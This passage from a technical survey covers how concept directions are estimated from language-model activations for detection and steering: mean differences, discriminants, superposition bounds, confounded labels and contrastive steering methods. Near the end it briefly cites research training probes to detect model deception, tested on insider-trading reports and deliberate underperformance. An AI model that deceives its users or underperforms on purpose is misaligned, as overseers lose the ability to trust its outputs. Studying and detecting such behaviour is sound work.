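| Examples per class | Cosine with v | AUROC, d = 4,096 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | above 0.999 |

With 100 examples per class, the mean difference is an excellent detector, but two thirds of its squared length is sampling error. Steering with it also adds small amounts of thousands of unrelated features. A high AUROC is therefore poor evidence that a vector is close to v, even without any confound.

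Matched pairs reduce the error because the nuisance features shared by both texts cancel. If the two texts share 90 of their 100 active nuisance features, the error falls from 200/n to 20/n, so 100 such pairs give the same error as 1,000 unmatched examples per class.

A sparse dictionary could also help if it contained the true features. With 100,000 equally frequent features and 100 examples per class, the typical error in any one nuisance coefficient is about 0.004, while the concept's coefficient is 1, so keeping only the largest coefficients would remove nearly all the error. The weak results of Zhao and colleagues' filter suggest that real dictionaries do not match the true features that closely.

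Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested the mean difference on synthetic activations with a known concept direction. They varied the number of dimensions from 512 to 5,120, the number of features from 1 to 100 per dimension, the number of active features from 20 to 120, and the largest allowed cosine between feature directions from 0.04 to 0.24. They also varied the gap between the concept's average strength in the two classes. For each of 6,000 runs they drew 400 pairs and computed a signal-to-noise ratio,

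SNR = ‖Δμ‖² / (tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₀)).

Its rank correlation was 0.91 with the cosine between Δμ and the true direction, −0.33 with the number of active features, and −0.01 with the largest allowed cosine.

The sampling-error formula predicts most of this. If the nuisance features are independent of the label, the squared length of the estimated Δμ is the true squared length plus (tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₀))/n, on average. It follows that

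cosine² ≈ 1 − 1/(n·SNR).

With n fixed at 400, the SNR determines the cosine apart from chance. The overlap between features doesn't matter because it doesn't enter the trace. The number of active features does enter the trace, but its correlation is weak, probably because the experiment varied it by a factor of only 6 while varying the squared gap between the classes by a factor of 81.

Anyone with labelled activations can compute the SNR and apply the formula. With 100 examples per class and an SNR of 0.02, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.7 with the mean difference that unlimited data would give. The formula can't detect a confound, because a confound lengthens Δμ and raises the SNR.

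Bhattarai and Alhanai also computed the SNR for 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety in six language models. It correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the mean difference steered the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They steered with multiples of the unscaled Δμ, so a longer vector changed the activations more, which may account for part of the correlation. On the persona datasets, though, the SNR predicted steering better than ‖Δμ‖² alone in five of the six models. They did not measure side effects or test any other estimator.

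### Storing features and reading them

A network can store more features than a linear filter can reliably read. In the simplest case, from Shi and colleagues, a network stores two rare features in one dimension, one with weight +1 and the other with weight −1, so that h = z₁ − z₂. Setting negative values of h to zero recovers z₁ except when both features are present. The best linear decoder for z₁ is h/2, which leaves half the variance of z₁ unexplained.

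Detecting a feature is easier than recovering its value. If each feature is present 1% of the time, using h to detect the first feature gives an AUROC of 0.995. The AUROC is high because the second feature is usually absent, and when it is present alone, it moves the score away from those of the positive examples.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) works out how many dimensions each kind of reading requires. It assumes that h is a weighted sum of m feature directions, with no noise and at most k nonzero weights.

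- If the decoder may be nonlinear, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder searches for the weights with the smallest ‖z‖₁ that reproduce h, and it has to know the feature directions.
- If each feature must have a linear filter that recovers its value to within ε, the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Growth in proportion to k²·log m is enough.

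The required dimension d grows with k² because the filters must work for every combination of k features, including the one where all the interference has the same sign. To keep the total below ε, each overlap must be below about ε/k. Typical overlaps are 1/√d, so d must be at least on the order of k²/ε².

Their lower bound holds for any set of filters, so it applies to mean differences, LDA and ridge probes. Adding an offset and an increasing activation function, such as the ReLU in many SAE encoders, doesn't change the growth rate.

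Garg and colleagues also show that a feature's filter and pattern can be almost perpendicular, so a low cosine between a good detector and a good steering vector is not a sign that either is wrong. Each filter needs to be nearly perpendicular only to the patterns of the *other* features. A filter w that responds with 1 to its own pattern v has a cosine of 1/(‖w‖‖v‖) with it. If the filters and patterns all have lengths close to 1, a feature's filter and pattern must therefore nearly coincide. A filter can point far from a unit-length v only if the filter is long, and a long filter amplifies noise.

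### What the bounds mean for 4,096 dimensions

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) gives an example with a million features, 100 of them active. It estimates that nonlinear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding needs 20,000, and notes that a typical layer has 4,096. Both estimates set every unknown constant in the formulas to 1, and the true constants could change the comparison completely. The filters that Garg and colleagues construct in their proof would need 2.2 million dimensions for an error below 0.5. Their lower bound also applies only when ε is above √5·k^(3/2)/√m, which is 2.2 here, larger than the features themselves. The formulas show how the required number of dimensions grows with k, but not whether 4,096 is enough.

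A bound from September 2026 is closer to what someone with one probe wants to know. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes one set of k active features instead of requiring success on all sets at once. The directions are random unit vectors, each serving as its own filter, and the feature strengths are at most 1. Without noise, all m readings are then within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

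d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ).

The requirement now grows with k rather than k² because random interference mostly cancels. In simulations with up to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, a normal approximation to the interference predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

The table shows how many features can be active under each guarantee, assuming d = 4,096, a million features and an error below 0.5. For probabilistic guarantees, it also assumes a 99% probability of success.

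| What the filters must get right | Based on | Active features allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every feature, in every combination | Garg and colleagues | 4 |
| Every feature, in one typical combination | Vompa | 26 |
| One feature, in one typical combination | Vompa | 96 |

These numbers are safe minimums, and the real limits are higher. The last row applies to detecting a single concept in ordinary text, and it gives little reason to give up linear estimators. The k² result matters more for a system that must read every feature correctly, even on inputs an adversary has chosen.

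Vompa's probability is over random dictionaries, whereas a trained network has only one. The result still carries over on average, because if each set of features fails for at most 1% of dictionaries, a typical dictionary fails on only a small share of sets. The assumption that features are active together regardless of their directions is less realistic, since related features in real text tend to occur together and have similar directions.

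### New combinations of features

Superposition can make a probe fail when familiar features occur in new combinations. In the example with three vectors 120° apart, suppose each active feature has a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Features 1 and 2 occur together in half the training data, and features 2 and 3 in the other half. The probe's task is to tell whether feature 1's strength is above 0.5.

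The filter with responses (1, 0, −1) to the three features does this perfectly with a threshold of 0.5, because its score is z₁ on the first kind of example and −z₃ on the second. When features 1 and 3 occur together for the first time, the score is z₁ − z₃, so the probe misses three quarters of the positive cases and its accuracy falls to 62.5%. The direction v₁, with responses (1, −½, −½) and a threshold of 0.25, would reach 87.5% accuracy on the new combination.

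The mean difference doesn't recover v₁ from this training set. Feature 3 never occurs with the concept, so it acts as a confound, and the responses of the mean difference are proportional to (1, −0.2, −0.8). Adding examples where feature 3 and the concept occur together would address the cause, while switching estimators would help only a little.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the same kind of shift with up to 10,000 synthetic features. In training, the target feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list, and at test only with features from the second half. They compared a linear probe, several kinds of SAE, and classical sparse coding, which solves a separate lasso problem for each activation h:

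minimize ½‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

An SAE's encoder approximates this solution in a single step. Classical sparse coding takes a hundred or more steps and learns the dictionary D by alternately updating the codes z and D.

Sparse coding with the true dictionary reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations. With a learned dictionary, it reached 0.92 for 500 features, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. For 100 features in 47 dimensions and at least 1,000 training examples, it reached 0.88 and the probe reached 0.68. At 10,000 features, dictionary learning failed and sparse coding did worse than the probe. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

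Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the dictionary because replacing an SAE's encoder with the full lasso solution, while keeping its dictionary, did not close the gap with classical dictionary learning. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery of the true features, most SAEs scored 0.15 to 0.4 with either encoder, while classical dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. With 5,000 features, tuning λ raised one SAE's score from about 0.25 to 0.4, but the true dictionary gave about 0.95. The learned columns had the right lengths, but with 5,000 features their cosine with the true directions was only 0.2 to 0.35, and classical dictionary learning did no better. With 100 features, an SAE that always keeps a fixed number of features was an exception and reached a cosine of 0.93.

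This is good evidence about the cause of failure in the synthetic data, but weaker evidence against linear probes on real activations, because the synthetic problems are much more crowded. With 10 active features in 47 dimensions, √(k/d) is 0.46, about three times the value for 100 features in 4,096 dimensions.

They also compared the methods on eight text-classification datasets with activations from two language models. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

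| Model | Linear probe | SAE | Sparse coding, learned dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

Sparse coding beat the probe by less than 0.2 points in both models. The test used ordinary held-out texts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge that no public benchmark withholds combinations of natural-language concepts. There is therefore no evidence yet from a real model that sparse coding handles new combinations better than a ridge probe.

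Better encoders may still help in some networks. Vompa added a few rounds of correction to an SAE's encoder and measured how much the network's loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation. This test doesn't measure the quality of a concept direction. In CLIP, a model of images and text, eight rounds reduced the rise in loss from 0.056 to 0.023. In Qwen3-4B, the same correction increased it from 0.100 to 0.125, but picking features one at a time, strongest first, reduced it to 0.041.

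### When interference helps

Interference between correlated features can carry information, although the √(k/d) calculation treats it as noise. Suppose two words always occur together. A network can store both along the same direction, each with length 1/√2. Reading either word along its own vector then gives ½ from the word itself and ½ from its partner, for a total of 1. The squared lengths add up to 1, compared with 2 for two separate unit vectors, so a penalty on large weights favours this arrangement. If one word occurs alone, the readings for it and its absent partner are both ½.

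In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found this kind of arrangement in small autoencoders trained on real text. Each input recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words like "the", occurred in a Wikipedia passage. The network had to compress this list into a few hundred dimensions and reconstruct it. Words that occur together got overlapping directions, so "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The network hardly reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but in 81% of the passages that contained it, the other words improved the reconstruction. In similar passages that didn't mention the band, a negative offset and a ReLU suppressed most of the false readings.

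They also fitted linear decoders to see which words need that nonlinear step. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder explained at least half the variance for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with the nonlinear decoder. This suggests that linear estimators work best for common concepts. They may still detect rarer ones, since explained variance can be low while the AUROC is high, as with the two features in one dimension.

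Related features can interfere far more than the formula for random directions predicts. Five active features that each have a cosine of 0.3 with the concept add 1.5 to the score, about ten times the typical total from 100 unrelated features. A detector for "Christmas" may then score a passage about December, snow and presents as high as one that mentions Christmas.

On text like the training data this can help, because the related words are real evidence for the concept. Prieto and colleagues note that the help becomes less reliable when the correlations in new data differ from those in training. Detecting the concept itself therefore requires training passages about December that don't mention Christmas. These passages balance the December feature between the classes and add within-class variance along its direction, which LDA and ridge probes can use to lower their response to that feature.

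## Correlated concepts and confounded labels

In ordinary text, a concept rarely varies alone. Positive reviews, for example, may also differ from negative ones in length, genre or language. A nuisance feature like these can vary among examples that share a label, which spreads out the activations within each class, and its average can differ between the classes, which shifts the class means. The within-class covariance contains the information a detector needs to cancel the variation within classes, but none about the difference in averages.

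In the weighted-sum model, Δμ = v + Σ_j δ_j·u_j, where the class shift δ_j is the average of z_j over examples with the concept minus its average over examples without it. The class shifts don't appear in Σ_W, because Σ_W measures variation around each class's own mean.

Random labelling errors do less harm than a confound. If a random share ε of the examples in each class belongs to the other class, the mean difference shrinks to (1 − 2ε)Δμ but keeps its direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports that, in language models, random corruption and mislabelling did not systematically change the direction of the steering vector, but examples that all showed some other behaviour tilted it toward that behaviour.

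### A class shift in the two-dimensional example

Suppose the average of z is 1 higher with the concept than without it, and everything else stays the same. Then

Δμ = (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8),

which has a cosine of 0.89 with v. Σ_W has not changed, so the discriminant is proportional to (2.96, −1.72), with a cosine of 0.86. The mean difference lies 27° from v on the side toward u, and the discriminant lies 30° from v on the other side. Since the ridge family runs from one to the other, one of its members, at λ = 2.15, points exactly along v.

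Nothing in the concept labels singles out that λ. Write z as y + z′, where z′ has the same average in both classes. The model becomes

h = y·v + (y + z′)·u + noise = y·(v + u) + z′·u + noise.

The same formula also describes an unconfounded dataset whose true direction is (1.6, 0.8). The two datasets have the same distribution of activations and labels, so no estimator can distinguish them, however many examples it gets.

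### Two confounds in language models

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained logistic probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, the probes from these layers had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

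Two directions, t_G and t_P, explain this. Truth moves activations along t_G whatever the wording. It also moves them along t_P, but negation reverses that movement. The displacement from false to true is therefore t_G + t_P in affirmative statements and t_G − t_P in negated ones. The inner product of these displacements is ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖², which is negative when t_P is longer than t_G. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in the middle layers t_G became dominant and the probes transferred well. If the training set has no negated statements, Σ_W doesn't show the problem, because movement along t_P always coincides with truth.

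Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a case where the model's success was confounded with the correct label. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to say whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it. It almost always answered "entailment", so it was right on nearly all the entailments and wrong on all 4,957 contradictions. A steering vector built from these successes and failures was meant to repair its reasoning. Adding the vector only on contradiction problems raised accuracy on them to 100%, but adding it on entailment problems lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" there too. With a vector from the first principal component, accuracy on entailment problems fell to 44.2%. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing successes and failures by label as one remedy,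 but that requires some contradictions that the model got right, and here there were none.

### Using information about the nuisance feature

*Matched pairs* need no labels for z, because the nuisance features that the two texts share cancel in the difference h₁ − h₀. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) takes the dominant direction of such differences between true and false statements in 14 models. However, features that change along with the concept don't cancel. For example, replacing "France" with "Italy" after "Paris is in" makes the statement false and also makes the text less probable.

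Some behaviours have no natural counterpart to pair with. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common substitute, subtracting the mean activation over the whole dataset from the mean over examples with the behaviour. That vector still points along Δμ, so it contains the same confounds.

*Balanced sampling* requires at least a rough value of z for each example. One selects or reweights examples until z has the same average in both classes, which sets δ to zero. This works only if both classes contain examples with similar values of z. Even a small balanced set can help. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports that 1,000 labelled images in which the factors varied independently were enough to significantly reduce the entanglement of two correlated factors.

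*Joint regression* uses all the examples. One fits

h = a + y·b + z·c + residual

by least squares, separately for each coordinate of h. Within a class only z and the noise vary, so the fit gives c = Cov_W(h, z)/Var_W(z), where the subscript means that both are computed within classes. In the example this is 4u/4 = u. The residual averages zero in both classes, which leaves

b = Δμ − δ·c = (1.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 0).

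The regression recovers v exactly. It also reduces sampling error, because z no longer counts as noise. With 100 examples per class, its expected squared error is about 0.011, compared with 0.09 for the mean difference, measured from its own confounded target.

Joint regression has three weaknesses:

- A strong correlation ρ between y and z multiplies the sampling variance of b by 1/(1 − ρ²). That is only 1.06 in the example. It would be about 10 at ρ = 0.95, the correlation that Marks and Tegmark found between truth and probability in Spanish statements.
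- Errors in z leave part of the confound behind. If half of the measured within-class variance of z is error, c comes out half as long as u, and b = (1.3, 0.4), which is 17° from v.
- It corrects only for the nuisance features that someone thought to measure.

The regression has to predict the activations h from the labels y and z. If it predicts y and z from h instead, the least-squares weights for y are the discriminant again, and including z as a second target does not change them. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) proves more generally that, in a linear model with correlated normal sources, the best prediction does not invert the mixing even with labels for every source, because it uses the correlation in the training data to compensate for noise.

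Even without labels for z, several datasets in which the correlation differs can help. If the class shift is a in one dataset and b in another, subtracting one mean difference from the other gives (a − b)·u, and so the direction of u. This is enough to build a filter that ignores z, but v is still known only up to an added multiple of u. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids that ambiguity by assuming that stable and spurious features occupy perpendicular subspaces. It also shows that the stable subspace can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data, if the datasets don't differ in how the spurious features behave. A few datasets with very different correlations can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

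### Removing a nuisance direction

Suppose someone knows u but has no values of z. An obvious step is to project u out of the mean difference:

(1.6, 0.8) − 1.6·u = (0.64, −0.48) = v − 0.6·u.

This direction is an excellent detector because it doesn't respond to z at all, and its AUROC is 0.87 whatever the class shift. It is worse than the uncorrected mean difference for steering, with a cosine of 0.80, because it adds the concept but also subtracts 0.6 units of the nuisance feature. The projection removes the confound, but it also removes the part of v that overlaps with u. In thousands of dimensions this overlap is often small and the projection does little harm, but related concepts can overlap a lot.

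Usually u has to be estimated too, and the same correlation can mix the concept of interest into that estimate. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier for grassy backgrounds that relies on a cow's horns, so that removing its direction also removes part of "cow". The paper's method fits classifiers for both concepts together and requires the two weight vectors to be perpendicular.

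A related method, SPLICE, removes all linear information about z while exactly preserving the covariance between activations and y. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed it to protect information about the main task when erasing an attribute such as gender. It is unsuitable for estimating v because the covariance with y is proportional to Δμ, so SPLICE leaves the mean difference unchanged, including the confound.

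### Separating many concept vectors at once

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, apply the requirement of right angles to a whole list of concepts. They start from pattern-based vectors, which for a two-valued label point along the mean difference. They put the n vectors, scaled to unit length, in the rows of a matrix C and minimize

L = L_fit + α·‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

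where L_fit measures how well the vectors describe the activations and the second term sums the squared cosines between different concepts. A weight β can make the penalty stronger for chosen pairs.

They tested this on two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, using two datasets. CelebA contains photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, and beards and neckties often occur together in it. The other dataset contains drawn birds in which each type of beak came with one particular type of tail 70% of the time. After 300 passes of fine-tuning, the vectors were almost perfectly perpendicular in all four combinations of classifier and dataset. The average AUROC usually rose at first and then settled slightly below where it began. On CelebA with VGG16, values of α from 10⁻⁴ to 1 gave both perpendicular vectors and good detection, while much larger values ruined detection. The change in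 AUROC varied between concepts, with "pale skin" gaining the most and "young" losing the most.

A stable AUROC is weak evidence that the new directions are more correct. The test images have the same correlations as the training images, so dropping a confound can lower a vector's AUROC and keeping it can raise it. The right angle between the new directions isn't evidence either, since the method imposes it. In the two-dimensional example, v and u are 53° apart, so the errors in any perpendicular pair of estimates must add up to at least 37°. Rotating the two separately estimated vectors apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular would leave the concept vector only 6° from v, but the nuisance vector 30° from u.

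In a more informative test, they stamped a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a VGG16 model would learn the timestamp as a shortcut for "blond". They also added a white box to 50% of the stamped images and 10% of the rest. To correct the model, they subtracted activations along the timestamp vector. With the ordinary vector, accuracy improved slightly on a test set where every image was stamped, but dropped significantly on clean images. With the vector fine-tuned at α = 1 and β = 100, the model did well on both. In a separate image generator, the ordinary "necktie" vector also added moustaches and glasses, while the perpendicular one added only the necktie, although the evidence for this is a few example pictures. The method needs labels for every concept it separates, so it can't remove an unlabeled confound.

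### Learning the nuisance from other classes

People who steer language models often have examples of many concepts but no labels for topic or style. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use the other concepts to find out which directions are nuisances. Their method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), has four steps:

1. Average the class means to get a grand mean μ_G, and compute each class's displacement m_c = μ_c − μ_G.
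2. Compute each class's scatter around the grand mean, S_c = Σ_c + m_c·m_cᵀ.
3. For the target class t, subtract r times the average scatter of the other classes, A_t = S_t − r·avg(S_c), and take the k leading eigenvectors of A_t.
4. Project m_t onto the subspace they span, and steer with the result.

The eigenvectors maximize the target's mean squared projection minus r times that of the other classes. A direction along which every class varies, such as topic, gets a low value.

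The resulting direction depends strongly on the weight r. In the two-dimensional example, suppose there are many other classes, all centred near the grand mean and with the same covariance as the target. Then m_t = (1.6, 0.8) and A_t = m_t·m_tᵀ − (r − 1)·Σ_W. With k = 1, setting r = 1 leaves the confounded direction unchanged. At r = 5/3 the result is exactly v, at r = 3 its cosine with v falls to 0.90, and for very large r the direction approaches (0.8, −0.6), the perpendicular to u. One can't determine the right value from the class labels, so one has to tune r by looking at the steered output.

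Xenos and colleagues tested the idea by planting a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, grouped the instructions into five topics, and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The score is the harmonic mean of ratings from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. Training on the skewed set lowered the score of the unprojected shift m_t by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306, and that of CCS by 12%, to 0.543. An oracle that deleted the planted direction scored 0.583. The cosine with the planted direction was 0.849 for m_t and 0.071 for CCS, so the projection removed most of the planted direction.

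This is good evidence about confounds that other classes share, such as topic, which can vary among texts about any concept. But if a stylistic quirk appears only in the target class's examples, the objective rewards it just as it rewards the concept.

The main comparison covers three models and four benchmarks. The table shows scores on AxBench, where the differences were largest. The fixed setting uses k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept.

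| Model | Unsteered | Mean difference | Best other steering method | CCS, fixed | CCS, tuned | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.03 |

Tuned CCS beat all six other steering methods in all 12 combinations, and CCS with the fixed setting did so in 10. On the other benchmarks, which covered truthful answers, personality traits and emotions, CCS also beat prompting, but some margins over other steering methods were tiny, such as 83.1 against 82.9 out of 100 for personality in Llama. Twenty-three human raters, who didn't know which method had produced each text, ranked five of the conditions in the same order as the automatic judge. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen, the share of replies that were both fluent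 and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, and from 36% to 10% with the mean difference.

Most of the gain comes from the projection. It raised the AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 when applied to the plain mean difference, and by 0.17 to 0.19 when applied to m_t. Using five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit, and the score began to decline with 50.

It is less certain how much of this lead comes from removing confounds. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r for each concept by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, and then chose the steering strength that scored best on those prompts. The chosen r ranged from 0 to 300 and was 0 for 5 of the 21 combinations of model and emotion. Setting r to 0 turns off the penalty and keeps the leading directions of the target's own scatter. They also averaged activations over all the tokens of a prompt. Such averages can turn a difference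 in text length into a large component of the mean difference, as the massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B show, and the projection may be removing that component. The lead also shrinks when fluency and relevance have to be high. On the 11 AxBench concepts where every method cleared the strictest usable threshold, CCS improved on the unsteered models by 91% and a method based on principal components by 87%.

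CCS also needs enough examples of each class to estimate that class's scatter, and other classes that differ from the target in the right way. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) shows that the second condition can be hard to meet. Vectors for specific types of medical error lay mostly along one shared direction from correct to incorrect answers, and steering with that shared component lowered performance by 12.1 percentage points. Contrasting one type of error with another, without any correct answers, still gave a vector whose cosine with the shared direction was 0.86.

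### When to keep a confound

A confound is evidence about the label for as long as the two stay correlated. The table shows the results of applying the detectors in the two-dimensional example to new data with a different class shift in z. The first two detectors were trained on data with a shift of 1, and the last on data with no shift.

| Class shift in new data | Mean difference | Discriminant | Discriminant from balanced data |
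| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Using the confound raises the discriminant's AUROC by 0.01 on data like the training set but lowers it by 0.03 if the correlation reverses, so balancing the training data gives up little and avoids a larger loss. Both effects are small because z varies so much within each class that the discriminant relies on it very little. If z were constant within each class, Σ_W would be round and the discriminant would coincide with the mean difference. Its AUROC would then be 0.99 on data like the training set and 0.50 after a reversal. Covariance correction therefore gives some protection against a confound, but only if the confound varies within the classes.

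Keeping the confound makes sense for a detector that will only see data from the same source, such as a filter for one company's customer reviews, but it is risky for a detector that has to work on data from elsewhere. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that grade language learners' proficiency from their writing. The average agreement score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.587 on texts from the training collections and 0.379 on other collections, where the probes were only 0.043 better than a simple baseline. The paper attributes the drop to the probes learning the language and topic of the texts.

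There is rarely a reason to keep the nuisance component when steering. Adding (1.6, 0.8) raises the nuisance feature by one unit for every unit of the concept, even if the two never occur together in the text being processed.

The choice requires knowledge of what the features mean, which activations and labels don't supply. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect deception in role-playing scenarios, then tested them on reports of insider trading and on deliberate underperformance. Neither statistics from the role-playing data nor those from the new data identified the principal components on which a probe transfers. A language model acting as judge identified some of these components without seeing any of the new data.

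## Whether the direction that detects best also steers best

The best direction for detection depends only on how activations are distributed, while the best direction for steering also depends on what the later layers do with an altered activation. An exact formula gives the best steering direction for small pushes, but it contains two quantities that we can't determine from labelled activations.

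### The best small push

Let b(h) be a number that measures the behaviour one wants to change, such as the log odds of a positive next word against a negative one. Its gradient g lists how fast b changes with each entry of h. To first order, adding a vector w to h changes b by gᵀw.

For the side effect, let K be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the next-token probabilities move, over a set of unrelated texts. K is zero without a push and never negative, so it has no first-order term. For small pushes

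K ≈ ½·wᵀFw, with F = average of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where p lists the next-token probabilities and J contains the derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to h. F is the Fisher information matrix, and it describes how sensitive the predictions are to a push in each direction.

Maximizing gᵀw at a fixed side effect κ is the same problem as maximizing Fisher's ratio, with g in place of Δμ and F in place of Σ_W. If F is invertible, the solution is

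w ∝ F⁻¹g, with effect √(2κ·gᵀF⁻¹g),

and a push along any other direction w has the effect √(2κ)·gᵀw / √(wᵀFw).

Labelled activations determine Δμ and Σ_W, but not g or F, so every estimator covered so far is a guess at F⁻¹g. Two networks with the same lower layers but different upper layers would produce the same labelled activations, and therefore the same mean difference and discriminant, but might need to be steered in quite different directions.

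How good each guess is depends on the later layers. In the three-variance example, the within-class variances are 100, 1 and 0.01, and Δμ = (1, 1, 0.1). Suppose the later layers use the best linear detector for the concept, so that g = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ.

- If the predictions are equally sensitive in all directions, F is the identity and LDA is the best push. At the same side effect, the mean difference has 14% of LDA's effect.
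- If the predictions are most sensitive where activations vary least, so that F = Σ_W⁻¹, the best push is F⁻¹g = Δμ. LDA then has 71% of the mean difference's effect.
- If F = I + λΣ_W⁻¹, a mixture of the two, the best push is exactly the ridge direction (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

So a model could use the discriminant to read a concept and still respond best to steering along the mean difference. One can also compute g and F by differentiating through the later layers. Park and colleagues' dual steering does something close to this at the last layer, where F equals Cov(γ | λ), using a probe in place of g.

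### Detection and steering along one family

Sadeghi and Becker ran the most direct test of whether the direction that detects best also steers best. They compared ridge directions at 13 values of λ, from 0.001τ, near the covariance-corrected direction, to 1,000τ, near the mean difference Δμ, and also tested Δμ itself. Here τ is the average within-class variance. They used one layer, a little below the middle, in each of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they used the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, with 5,882 true and false reference answers. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They estimated the directions on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half.

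The steering effect on truthfulness is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after "Overall, the experience was". All directions were compared at the same side effect, K, measured on 200 neutral sentences. K was set to the side effect of a modest push along the mean difference, which was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats.

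Detection was best near λ = τ (AUROC 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference), while steering was best between 10τ and 316τ. The table lists the values of λ whose results were within one standard error of the best. The last two columns give steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. For the last column, Sadeghi and Becker used one part of the held-out data to choose λ and the other to measure the effect.

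| Concept and model | Texts | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at chosen λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | original | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| | matched | τ–3τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | original | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| | matched | τ–3τ | 100τ | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | original | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 |
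| | matched | 0.3τ–τ | 3τ–10τ | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | original | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| | matched | 32τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | original | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| | matched | 3τ–10τ | 32τ–316τ | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | original | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| | matched | 3τ | 10τ–Δμ | 0.54 | 0.99 |

In the original runs, a direction that detected truthfulness well steered weakly, and no intermediate direction clearly beat the mean difference. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), and an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56% larger effect.

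Much of that gain seems to come from using different texts for detection and steering. The sentiment detector used the first 120 words of a review, while steering acted on the first 24 words plus the "Overall" phrase. When both used the steering prompt, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. This control is imperfect because it also shortened the texts used to compute the directions, which lowered the best AUROC by 0.014 to 0.025.

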